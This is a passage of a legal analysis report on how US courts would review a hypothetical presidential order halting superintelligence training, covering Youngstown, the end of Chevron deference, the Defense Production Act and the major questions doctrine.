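# How US courts would review an executive order halting superintelligence work

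## What an executive halt would be and where a president's power comes from

An executive halt on superintelligence would be an order from the president of the United States that stops companies from training more powerful AI systems, without a new act of Congress. Superintelligence here means AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. No president has issued such an order, and the current one, Donald Trump, opposes the idea. But some frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have called for a slower pace. *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (Boak, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published an essay in September 2026 asking for slower development, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI seconded it. If this president or a later one wanted a halt, could the president impose it by order, and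 would the order survive in court?

An executive order is an instruction from the president to executive branch officials. According to Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission*, an entry on a November 2025 order about AI for science, the president usually directs officials to take or stop some action, cites the authority for it, and publishes the numbered order in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. Officials obey because they work for the president. Companies don't work for the president, and an executive order carries no fines or prison terms of its own, so it binds a company only through a statute or, rarely, the Constitution. Under such a statute, Congress gives an official the power to issue a certain kind of command, the president tells the official to use it, and a company that disobeys faces whatever penalty the statute sets.

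Trump's quarrel with Anthropic in February 2026 illustrates the difference. In a post carried by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, he directed every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. That command applied to the agencies as Anthropic's customers. To pressure Anthropic itself, the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950, a statute that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Four months later, Congress let a foreign surveillance law lapse, and Trump talked about extending it by executive order. An administration official told The Washington Times (2026) that such an order would have "serious limitations" and could not fully replace the law. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, similarly objected to an executive order against state AI laws, saying that Congress could in theory override the states but an executive order could not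 (Michigan Public, 2025).

### The steel seizure case

The leading case on presidential orders that no statute authorizes is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a strike for 9 April 1952 after months of failed wage talks. President Harry Truman feared that a stoppage would cut off weapons production, so hours before the strike he ordered the secretary of commerce, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Truman cited no particular statute, only the Constitution, the laws in general and the president's role as commander in chief.

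Truman had other tools. Under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, the government could have asked a court to postpone the strike for 80 days. The DPA at that time also contained a procedure for requisitioning property, which the government's lawyers dismissed as too cumbersome for the crisis. But while writing the Taft-Hartley Act, Congress had considered and rejected an amendment that would have provided a general power to seize plants in labor disputes. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning, and Congress took no action.

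The steel companies sued. A district judge forbade the seizure on 30 April, and the Supreme Court upheld that ruling by six votes to three on 2 June, less than eight weeks after Truman signed the order. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the president's power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. He found that no statute authorized the seizure. A commander in chief's authority over armies in the field did not extend to taking private property at home to keep a labor dispute from stopping production. The president's duty to execute the laws did not justify the seizure either, because someone else must make the laws he executes. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, writing for the three dissenters, thought that Truman had only kept steel production going until Congress could decide, and that the many defense laws Congress had passed for the war supported his action.

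Courts now rely less on Black's opinion than on the concurrence of Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential acts by what Congress had done:

1. Congress has authorized the act, expressly or by implication. The president then acts with all the power that Congress can delegate as well as the president's own, and a challenger carries a heavy burden.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the two branches may share authority or where its distribution is uncertain. Here the outcome tends to depend on events more than on legal theory.
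3. Congress has expressed or implied a contrary will. The president's power is at its "lowest ebb", and the act stands only if the Constitution gives the president the power and shuts Congress out.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last group because Congress had legislated on seizures and had chosen other methods. Presidents seldom win cases in that group. A president did win in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), a case about how passports record a birth in Jerusalem, because the Constitution gives the president alone the power to recognize foreign states. It gives the president no such exclusive power over private data centres. Jackson also refused to read an unwritten emergency power into the Constitution, remarking that its framers suspected "that emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies". A president who called superintelligence an emergency would still need a statute granting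 the power to act on it.

### The example order

Suppose a president signs an order, which this report calls the example order, that bars anyone in the United States from beginning a new AI training run above a stated amount of computation for twelve months. A training run is the long calculation by which a developer produces a model from data, and engineers can estimate its size in advance by counting arithmetic operations. The order uses computation as a stand-in for the model's ability because nobody can measure in advance whether the finished model will outperform people. President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI also used computation, setting its main reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

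The president enforces the bar through three statutes, all of which Congress wrote for other purposes:

- Under the DPA, allocation orders control how data-centre capacity is used. Operators may not supply it to a run above the threshold.
- Under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) of 2018, the Commerce Department sends each frontier developer an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on that one company at once. The developer then needs permission to send its most advanced models or the technology behind them abroad.
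- Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, the president declares an emergency and restricts transactions in which a foreign interest helps to pay for or supply such a run.

Some of these tools apply much more broadly than others. Suppose an American developer trains a model in its own building in Texas, with American money, and keeps the model there. Export licensing matters little to it while nothing leaves the country or reaches a foreign person. IEEPA requires a foreign interest, and on these facts the government may struggle to find one beyond the supply of chips. The ban on that training run therefore depends almost entirely on the DPA's allocation power. The export letters and IEEPA limits would make evasion and foreign financing harder, but they could not keep the halt in force if a court struck down the allocation orders.

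The example order resembles Truman's in that a president commands private firms at home, on national security grounds, in a field Congress has not directly addressed. But Truman cited no particular statute, while the example order cites three. The government would argue that Congress authorized the halt when it passed the DPA, which would place the order in Jackson's first group and give it the strongest presumption of validity. The companies would reply that a power to steer resources toward defense work does not include a power to forbid a line of research. On that reading, the president has cited a statute that does not authorize the order, and the order falls outside the first group.

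If the order went beyond its statutes, its place in Jackson's three categories would depend on Congress, which has left a thinner record on AI than it had on plant seizures by 1952. Congress has enacted no general scheme for licensing or stopping AI training that the order could contradict, and it has held no vote on AI that obviously matches its 1947 rejection of an amendment allowing seizures. Challengers could cite the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which aims to keep the United States ahead in AI research, but a law that promotes a technology does not clearly forbid a pause in it. The order would therefore probably fall in the zone of twilight, and the government would have to rely on the constitutional arguments that failed for Truman. On Black's stricter view, an order of this kind fails without a statute to authorize it.

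The outcome therefore depends almost entirely on what the statutes mean, and lawyers who have studied related questions disagree. An analysis in Lawfare, an online journal of national security law, considered a mandatory government review of AI models. It rejected IEEPA and the Communications Act of 1934 as legal bases for such a review and called the DPA an unlikely stable basis. If those doubts hold for a review, a ban would be even harder to defend. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, gives the government a somewhat better chance under the DPA, at least when it wants an existing product on new terms, because the allocation clause is so broad. He also notes that presidents have barely used the clause since the Korean War. A court could also uphold the example order's export letters but strike down its bar on domestic training.

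### What presidents have ordered on AI since 2023

Biden came closest to compelling AI developers by executive order. Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies to report their training activities, the security of their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Rozenshtein points out that Biden cited only Title VII of the DPA, which covers information gathering. The power to compel and allocate is in Title I, and Rozenshtein calls moving from Title VII to Title I "an enormous escalation". The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, argued that even the reporting duty stretched the DPA beyond its text and history, since disclosure has little to do with boosting production or stockpiling goods.

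Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before any court had ruled on that use of the DPA. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the order against state AI laws, describes the Biden policy as an "attempt to paralyze this industry". Biden's order is therefore weak support for a halt. It shows that one administration thought the DPA reached AI companies, for a much milder purpose than a halt, and that the next could undo the policy by signing an order. A new president could also revoke a twelve-month halt that was still in force at the inauguration.

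Trump's own order on advanced models followed on 2 June 2026. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs agencies to build a classified process for testing the hacking abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary. Trump cited no particular statute, and the order didn't need one because it commands only officials. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, see continuity with the voluntary testing commitments that Biden obtained from developers in 2023, and say the framework could become a foundation for more substantial oversight. Olaizola Rosenblat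 (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, criticizes it for stopping short of a mandatory scheme.

Section 3(c) of the June order would do little to obstruct a halt. It provides that nothing in Section 3 authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing or releasing AI models. The clause governs only how that section is read, so it takes away no power that a statute confers, and a president could repeal it in the same document that ordered a halt. Companies could still quote it in court as a sign of how the administration understood its role in June 2026.

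On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Order 14434. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that agencies must now write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", except in statutes and existing documents. The order keeps the definition already in federal law, under which AI is a machine-based system that, for objectives set by humans, can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. That definition includes spam filters, so a halt on "super intelligence" in this sense would shut down ordinary office software. Anyone drafting a halt would have to define its target some other way, as the example order does with computation.

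Trump also told the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to draft a statutory definition for Congress. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc 2026) gives the deadline as 60 days, which ran out on 28 November. No draft appears to have become public by 5 December. *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill 2026), published ten days before the deadline, reports that some experts called the new name more aspirational than accurate. A draft would bind nobody until Congress enacted it, and a definition alone would not give the president power to stop anything.

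The rest of the administration's autumn programme also relied on cooperation. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reported that days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By early December, no mandatory halt on training had followed. The closest measure was a June 2026 Commerce Department letter that led to what the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, called a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The ban restricted access to a finished model but did not stop any training.

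### Trump's claim that existing law is enough

Trump does not concede that the president lacks the power to order a halt. KSL's *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe*, a Reuters story of 14 September 2026, quotes his reply to Amodei and the other executives: "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" Four days later, Phillips (2026), in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, reported that he meant the DPA, then due to expire in December, and existing national security laws. Trump showed no wish to use them for a halt, and Ma (2026), in *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system*, quotes his promise not to "hinder or stifle" the industry's growth.

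A president's statement about the law does not expand it, but this one indicates which statutes government lawyers would use. The criminal half of the claim does little to support a halt, because the federal laws that the June order tells the attorney general to prioritize, on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud, punish people who misuse AI. A company that trains a very large model on its own machines breaks none of them. A halt would therefore depend mainly on the regulatory half, but Phillips reported that experts warn nobody has ever tested these Cold War-era tools against frontier models.

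## How courts read statutes now that Chevron deference is gone

The first court to review such an order would have to decide what words such as "allocate" mean in the Defense Production Act of 1950. Until June 2024, federal courts often had to accept the government's reading of such words if it was reasonable. Lawyers called this rule Chevron deference, after *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984). The Supreme Court overruled it that month, and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means.

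### Chevron's two steps

Chevron was a dispute about air pollution. The Clean Air Act regulated each "stationary source" of emissions, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let states treat all the equipment in one industrial grouping as a single source, as though a bubble covered it. The Supreme Court upheld the EPA's rule with a two-step test:

1. The court asked whether Congress had directly addressed the precise question. If Congress's intent was clear, that intent settled the matter.
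2. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any permissible reading the agency offered, even if the judges would have read the statute differently.

The justices later explained the Chevron test as a presumption that when Congress leaves an ambiguity in a statute that an agency administers, it wants the agency to resolve that ambiguity.

Even Chevron deference might not have saved the example order. If the Commerce Department had read "allocate" to include allocating no data-centre capacity to large training runs, a court might have found that reading permissible at Chevron's second step. But by 2024 the Supreme Court had largely limited deference to readings that agencies adopted through formal procedures, such as rulemaking with public comment. It had also refused deference on questions of deep economic and political significance, which now fall under the major questions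 doctrine. A halt that took effect within days would not have gone through such procedures, and it would probably have raised a question of that significance.

### Loper Bright and section 706

The Supreme Court overruled Chevron in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a dispute over who pays for observers on herring boats. Federal law lets the government put observers on fishing boats to collect data, and it expressly makes the industry pay for them in three settings, which don't include Atlantic herring fishing. The National Marine Fisheries Service made herring boats pay anyway, at an estimated cost of up to $710 a day, which could cut an owner's annual returns by a fifth. Several family businesses sued, and the lower courts upheld the rule under Chevron. The Supreme Court sent the dispute back to the lower courts, with its three liberal justices dissenting.

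Chief Justice John Roberts based the decision on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute that governs most lawsuits against federal agencies. Under Section 706, the reviewing court "shall decide all relevant questions of law". The section sets lenient standards for other matters. Courts overturn a policy choice only if it is arbitrary or capricious, and findings of fact in formal proceedings only if they lack substantial evidence. It sets no such standard for questions of law, and Roberts took the omission to be deliberate. He also rejected Chevron's presumption that Congress means agencies to resolve ambiguities in the statutes they administer, because Congress often leaves a statute ambiguous by accident or never considered the question. In his view every statute has one best reading, and "if it is not the best, it is not permissible".

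Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that Congress would rather leave such gaps to agencies, which know the subject and answer to an elected president. Roberts replied that judges routinely handle technical statutes, with help from the parties and outside experts. A suit over the example order would be a hard test of that claim, because the judge might have to decide whether rented computing capacity is a "service" or a "facility" under the DPA, with engineers testifying for both sides.

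Roberts protected old readings only where a court had already upheld a particular agency action under Chevron. Those holdings still stand, but the government is unlikely to find one on the DPA's little-used allocation clause.

Section 706 does not govern every part of the example order, because Congress exempted some statutes from it, including the export control law. But Roberts traced judges' duty to interpret the law themselves to *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), long before the APA, so a court would probably interpret the exempt statutes independently too, if it could hear the case at all.

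### The weight an agency's view still carries

Under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), judges may still treat an executive agency's reading of a statute as informed guidance. Its weight depends on how thoroughly the agency considered the question, how well it reasoned and whether it has been consistent. Roberts kept this rule and added that a reading may be especially useful if the agency adopted it around the time Congress passed the statute and has held to it since, or if it rests on facts within the agency's expertise.

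Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Courts Wrestling With Agency Leeway After Chevron’s End* (2025) reported that appeals courts soon disagreed about how much weight this respect carries. Ryan Mulvey, who helped represent the herring companies, takes a narrow view in the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026). He argues that two 2025 Supreme Court decisions, *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* and *Bondi v. VanDerStok*, gave weight to long-standing and consistent practice because it helps show what the words meant when Congress enacted them. The foundation campaigns against agency power, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

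Skidmore would give a halt little support on either view. The Commerce Department's regulations help the government by providing for allocation directives that prohibit the use of a facility or service. But the department wrote them decades after 1950, and no administration has used them to stop a line of research. According to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from the legal research institute LawAI, the government used its related power over priority orders during the COVID-19 pandemic to speed up production of masks and ventilators. A developer could cite that history against the government, since a few courts have treated a break with past practice as a reason to doubt an agency's reading.

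### When the best reading is a grant of discretion

The government's most promising argument comes from another part of Loper Bright. Roberts accepted that a statute, on its best reading, may give an official a choice. He said such a statute might tell an agency to define a term, let it fill in the details of a scheme, or use flexible words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". A footnote gives two examples of flexible wording from environmental law, one that depends on "the judgment of" the EPA's administrator and one that depends on whether the administrator finds regulation "appropriate and necessary".

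A court that finds such a grant must still check that the Constitution allows Congress to hand over the power, determine the limits of that power, and make sure that the official reached the decision by sound reasoning within those limits. It does not consider whether it would have made the same choice.

Lawyers disagree about how much of Chevron this brings back. Hickman and Wildermuth (2025) point to two paragraphs of the opinion that leave agencies more room than the rest of it suggests. Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule went further in The New Digest's *Chevron By Any Other Name*, arguing that many or even all of the old Chevron cases could return under the label of delegation. Mulvey replies that a judge must now define the grant of authority before deferring to anything an agency does under it. Judge Amul Thapar of the Sixth Circuit, quoted in the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's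 *Can There Still Be “Implicit Delegation After Loper Bright”?*, would require Congress to grant the discretion expressly, for example with the word "appropriate". The DPA would pass Thapar's test because its allocation clause contains that word.

The herring dispute shows that an agency can still win without Chevron when a statute gives it discretion. Judge William Smith of the federal district court in Rhode Island upheld the observer rule under Chevron in 2021, then upheld it again without Chevron in July 2025, in *Relentless Inc. v. U.S. Department of Commerce*. The fisheries statute allows measures that officials determine to be "necessary and appropriate for the conservation and management of the fishery", and Smith read those words as a broad grant of discretion. He agreed with the boat owners that such wording does not let the government do whatever it wants at sea, but wrote that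 their reading would deprive the clause of any effect and that the statute's ten national standards already limited the agency. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page tracking the case listed an appeal as still pending in August 2026.

### How agencies have fared since 2024

The best available count suggests that agencies usually win when a court finds that the statute gives them discretion. Goodwin and Holm (2026), in *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, examined 91 lower-court decisions from the 14 months after Loper Bright. They counted a decision as a win if the court accepted the agency's reading of the statute, even if the court struck down the rule for another reason.

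| How the court resolved the question | Cases | Agency wins |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier ruling under Chevron controlled | 5 | 5 (100%) |
| The statute was unambiguous | 19 | 4 (21%) |
| The statute granted discretion | 18 | 16 (89%) |
| The court chose the best reading without finding such a grant | 49 | 27 (55%) |
| All cases | 91 | 52 (57%) |

For comparison, a 2017 study by Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker found that agencies won 77.4% of cases under Chevron and 56% under Skidmore. Goodwin and Holm also found that Skidmore made little difference after 2024. Courts applied some part of it in 15 of the 49 cases, and agencies won eight of those.

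These figures do not establish that a judge who finds discretion in the DPA would uphold a halt nine times in ten. Judges may be more likely to find discretion when they already think the agency stayed within its powers, and the sample has only 18 cases in which they did find it. *Deference Realities* (2026), a study of about 500,000 published appellate decisions, warns of many obstacles to inferring the effect of deference rules from win rates. Goodwin and Holm also counted disputes over matters such as the meaning of "crime of child abuse" in immigration law, which are a poor guide to how courts would treat an order that stops an industry's main work.

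Other evidence is consistent with a modest change. Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami* reports that Lindsay Clayton, a Justice Department lawyer, told a panel there had been no "massive unwinding" of regulation. Agencies still lose important cases under the new rule. In an October 2026 post, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation described a case in which the Eighth Circuit refused to defer to the Federal Reserve and invalidated its 21-cent cap on debit card swipe fees.

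### The government's reading of the DPA phrase

The DPA authorizes the president to allocate "materials, services, and facilities" in whatever manner, on whatever conditions and to whatever extent "he shall deem necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". Government lawyers would begin with "deem", which leaves the judgment to the president much as the EPA statute in Roberts's footnote leaves it to the administrator. They would add that Roberts gives "appropriate" as an example of a flexible word. The DPA also joins "necessary" and "appropriate" with "or", where the fisheries statute uses "and", so the president need only find a measure appropriate.

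A court would next consider the limits of the power Congress granted. The government would argue that data-centre capacity is plainly a facility or a service. Congress has repeatedly widened the act's definition of national defense, and official guidance cited by LawAI applies the power to cyberattacks, pandemics and catastrophic disasters. The government would also argue that a power to set the "extent" of an allocation includes setting it at zero for one use. Its lawyers could also cite a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The judges found that the EPA had discretion over how to allocate allowances for certain refrigerant gases, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Skips Challenge to Federal Agency Power*.

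If the court accepted both points, it would only have to examine the president's reasons. The government would offer evidence about what very large models might do and explain why a twelve-month bar on the largest runs would reduce the danger. The developer would then have to show that no reasonable official could have reached that judgment, which is much harder than showing a different policy would be better.

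### A developer's reading of the same phrase

A developer would concede that the clause grants the president some discretion but dispute what it covers. Grammatically, "as he shall deem" applies to the manner, conditions and extent of an allocation, not to the verb "allocate". The court would therefore decide what counts as allocating, even though the president may decide how to do it.

The developer would argue that to allocate something ordinarily means to share out a supply among users or purposes, and that the example order does not do this. It sends no chips to a defense contractor and reserves no machines for the military, and the operators could comply by leaving their data centres idle. If a prohibition counts as an allocation, a president could close any business by allocating it no electricity. The refrigerant case would then help the developer, because Congress itself had set up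 the programme that capped those gases and the EPA only divided what the cap allowed, whereas the president would set the cap under the example order.

The herring case has similar weaknesses as a precedent. Congress had already authorized observers on the boats, and the only dispute was who had to pay for them. The statute penalized owners who failed to pay for observers, which Smith took as a sign that Congress expected some owners to pay. The DPA's allocation clause doesn't mention a power to forbid research, and it has no limits comparable to the ten national standards that constrained the fisheries agency.

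The developer probably has the stronger argument about the meaning of "allocate", at least against an order that only forbids work. A president could strengthen the government's case by redirecting the blocked computing time, for instance by requiring data centres to use it for military work or for security testing of existing models. That would look more like an allocation, though a court might ask whether the government had any real use for so much computation. If the two readings were nearly equal in strength, the government could have won by default under Chevron's second step, but it no longer would.

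### What judges decide and what they leave to officials

*Loper Bright* changed the rule only for questions of law. Courts still give officials wide latitude on questions of fact and prediction, and the Supreme Court reaffirmed this in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A federal board had approved a railway to carry oil out of Utah, and the D.C. Circuit faulted its environmental study for neglecting the effects of more drilling and refining elsewhere. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that courts interpret statutes independently but must be at their most deferential when an agency makes scientific judgments or predictions.

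For the example order, judges would decide for themselves what "allocate" means, whether cloud computing is a "service", and whether "national defense", as Congress defined it, covers an accident with a private company's model when no foreign enemy is involved. They would give officials more freedom to judge how likely a run above the threshold is to produce a dangerous model, whether computation is a usable stand-in for ability, and whether developers would move their training abroad.

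Even with that freedom, an agency must consider the evidence and explain how it led to the decision. If the government set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, the figure Biden used, challengers would ask why a number chosen to trigger reports is suitable for a ban. They would also ask why the government relied on computation when Trump's June 2026 order selects models by testing their hacking abilities. They would direct these questions at the agencies that carry out the halt, because the APA does not cover the president's own findings.

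*Seven County* is also an imperfect precedent for reviewing a halt. The environmental law in that case requires agencies to study a project's effects but does not require them to reject it, so a court may examine forecasts that support a ban more closely. Mulvey considers it unsettled how *Loper Bright* fits with *Baltimore Gas*, the 1983 nuclear waste decision from which Kavanaugh drew his rule about predictions.

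Whether a pause in training would "promote the national defense" is a mixed question of law and fact, because it depends on both what the phrase means and what would happen during the pause. In the 1940s the Supreme Court sometimes deferred to agencies on mixed questions, such as whether a railroad that obtained its own coal was a coal "producer". Roberts wrote in Loper Bright that this deference extended only to decisions closely tied to an agency's findings of fact. A gas industry group later asked the Court whether judges may defer when an agency applies a statute to undisputed facts. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *American Gas Association v. Department of Energy* records that on 8 June 2026 the justices sent the case back to the D.C. Circuit after the government's lawyer conceded error, leaving that question unanswered. A developer would have to show that the national defense finding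 was unreasonable if a judge treated it as a prediction, but might need to show only that it was wrong if the judge treated it as the application of a legal term to undisputed facts.

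## The major questions doctrine and what triggers it

Under *Loper Bright*, the government wins a dispute over a statute if its reading is the best one. Under the major questions doctrine, it can lose even with the best reading, because an executive claim to power of vast economic and political significance needs clear authorization from Congress. A reading only slightly better than the alternatives may not meet that requirement. In *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine*, published in The Regulatory Review, law professor Ronald Levin takes "clear" to mean more statutory support than courts usually require.

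A court that applies the doctrine asks two questions:

1. Is the claimed power major? If it isn't, the court interprets the statute in the ordinary way.
2. If the power is major, did Congress clearly grant it?

The answer to the first question depends mostly on what the order does, and courts look for triggers that the Supreme Court identified in earlier cases. The answer to the second may differ for each of the three statutes the example order relies on.

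### From tobacco to student debt

In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over cigarettes under a 1938 statute, on the grounds that nicotine was a drug and cigarettes were devices for delivering it. The Supreme Court rejected that claim in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco* (2000). Justice Sandra Day O'Connor noted that the FDA had told Congress since 1914 that it had no such power. She also reasoned that the statute would have forced the FDA to ban cigarettes as unsafe, although Congress had passed six tobacco laws since 1965 on the assumption that cigarettes would stay on sale. She did not believe Congress would give an agency so important a decision in such cryptic terms.

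The Court used this reasoning only occasionally over the next two decades. Then, between August 2021 and June 2023, it ruled on five large executive programmes and stopped four of them.

| Case | Power claimed | Statute | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Brown & Williamson* (2000) | Regulate cigarettes as drug devices | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, 1938 | The whole tobacco industry | Rejected 5–4 |
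| *Alabama Association of Realtors v. HHS* (2021) | Ban evictions where COVID-19 was spreading | Public Health Service Act, 1944 | 6 to 17 million tenants at risk of eviction | Blocked 6–3 |
| *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022) | Require vaccination or weekly tests at firms with 100 or more employees | Occupational Safety and Health Act, 1970 | 84 million workers | Blocked 6–3 |
| *Biden v. Missouri* (2022) | Require vaccination of staff at hospitals and clinics that take federal money | Medicare and Medicaid provisions, 1965 | About 10 million health workers | Allowed 5–4 |
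| *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) | Make power companies shift from coal to cleaner generation | Clean Air Act, 1970 | Coal's share of electricity to fall from 38% to 27% by 2030 | Rejected 6–3 |
| *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) | Cancel student loans | HEROES Act, 2003 | About $430 billion owed by 43 million borrowers | Rejected 6–3 |

The government lost only partly because of the ban's scale. The eviction ban relied on a clause that lets health officials make rules they judge necessary to stop disease from spreading between states. The next sentence of the statute gives examples, such as fumigation and pest extermination. The majority thought an eviction ban had a much weaker connection to infection than those measures, and it worried that the government's reading would leave almost nothing outside the agency's reach. It also objected that the ban intruded on landlord-tenant law, which belongs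 to the states.

In the workplace case, the majority regarded COVID-19 as a general hazard that people also face at home and at sports events, not as an occupational one. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had never issued a comparable public health rule in its half-century history.

*West Virginia* was the first majority opinion to use the name "major questions doctrine". The EPA had normally based limits for power plants on the cleaner equipment a plant could install. Its 2015 Clean Power Plan instead set limits that coal plants could meet only by running less or by paying for cleaner generation elsewhere. Besides the cost, Roberts found it suspicious that the EPA had claimed this power under a seldom-used section of the Clean Air Act, that it had conceded in a budget request that it lacked some of the necessary expertise about the electricity grid, and that Congress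 had repeatedly declined to pass a similar programme.

The student loan plan had more support in the text of the statute. The HEROES Act lets the secretary of education "waive or modify" student aid rules in a national emergency, and nobody disputed that the pandemic was one. But before the pandemic, secretaries had used the act for small procedural changes, and Roberts did not accept that cancelling all or part of what most student borrowers owed was a modification.

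### Why the health workers' mandate survived

The Court decided *Biden v. Missouri* on the same day as the OSHA case. Both rules required vaccination during the pandemic and affected millions of people, but Roberts and Kavanaugh voted to block the OSHA rule and allow the one in *Missouri*.

The majority treated the health workers' rule differently for several reasons. Congress had told the secretary of health to set conditions he finds necessary for the health and safety of patients at facilities that receive Medicare and Medicaid money. Secretaries had long used that power to set detailed rules on infection control and staff qualifications. Hospitals were already used to vaccination requirements, and health workers' and public health organizations largely supported the rule. The majority conceded that the rule went further than earlier ones, but it was the same kind of rule, issued by the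 same agency for the purpose Congress had set. It was also a condition on federal funds, which a hospital could turn down at great cost, whereas the OSHA rule was a direct command to private employers.

Vast consequences alone therefore do not make a power major. The Regulatory Review describes the doctrine as applying to such consequences "at least if—or perhaps especially if" the agency is extending its reach in a new direction. The hedge is fair because the Court has never said whether novelty is necessary. The Court also has not set a threshold for the amount of money or number of people affected.

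The example order is more like the OSHA rule. It commands private companies, with no federal money attached, and does something the responsible officials have not done before. An order that only refused federal contracts to developers that trained above the threshold would be closer to *Missouri*, but a developer could give up the contracts and keep training.

### Three accounts of what the doctrine is

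The justices who apply the doctrine disagree about its basis, and their disagreement affects how much the government would have to prove.

Justice Neil Gorsuch regards the major questions doctrine as a rule that protects the Constitution's assignment of lawmaking to Congress. In a concurrence in *West Virginia*, which Justice Samuel Alito joined, he compared it to other rules that require Congress to speak plainly, such as the presumption that statutes do not apply to past conduct. On this view, a judge may have to reject the most natural reading of a broad statute because Congress did not expressly address the power in question. Gorsuch listed three triggers, any of which may be enough: the matter has great political significance, the government seeks to regulate a significant part of the economy or require billions of dollars in spending, or the government intrudes on an area that belongs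 to the states.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett rejected that version in *Nebraska*, because a judge who sets aside the best reading to protect some other value is no longer simply interpreting the text. She starts from how people understand instructions, using the example of a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and says to make sure the children have fun. If the babysitter takes them to a distant amusement park for two days, the words cover the trip, but most people would say the babysitter exceeded the instruction. They would think otherwise if the parent had left tickets to the park on the counter. Barrett treats the importance of a power as part of the context that shows what Congress meant, and other context can make the authorization clear even where express words do not.

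Kagan thinks the doctrine has no basis. She argued in *West Virginia* that the earlier cases, including the tobacco case, had used ordinary interpretation. In those cases, an agency had acted far outside its field, and its claim conflicted with the rest of the statute. In her view, Congress uses broad words so that agencies can deal with problems it can't foresee. She accused the majority, which professes to follow statutory text, of inventing "get-out-of-text-free cards" to avoid results it disliked.

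Kagan could still vote against the government despite her position on the doctrine. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the 2026 tariff case, she voted against the president on ordinary grounds, without relying on it. The Regulatory Review concludes that Barrett's support for the doctrine has become "nominal at best" and that the doctrine may matter less in future than it once seemed to. If so, a judge may spend less time deciding whether a halt is major and more on whether Congress would have used a word like "allocate" to permit one. The judge would still weigh the halt's importance against the government as part of the context.

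The opinions also use some of the same facts to answer different questions. Gorsuch treats the age of a statute and the agency's expertise as clues to whether an authorization is clear, while Roberts used much the same facts in *West Virginia* to show that the power was extraordinary in the first place. Roberts wrote for the majority, so lower courts must follow his opinion.

### How the example order fares on each trigger

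The money at stake is probably enough to trigger the doctrine. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026) reported that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026 and Alphabet up to $205 billion. Together, those budgets roughly equal the student debt at issue in *Nebraska*. They overstate the cost of a halt, because some of the spending is unrelated to AI and many of the machines could still run existing models. But in the eviction case, the Court found an economic effect of nearly $50 billion sufficient, using the rental aid Congress had provided as a proxy. A halt that disrupted an eighth of the two companies' planned spending would exceed that amount.

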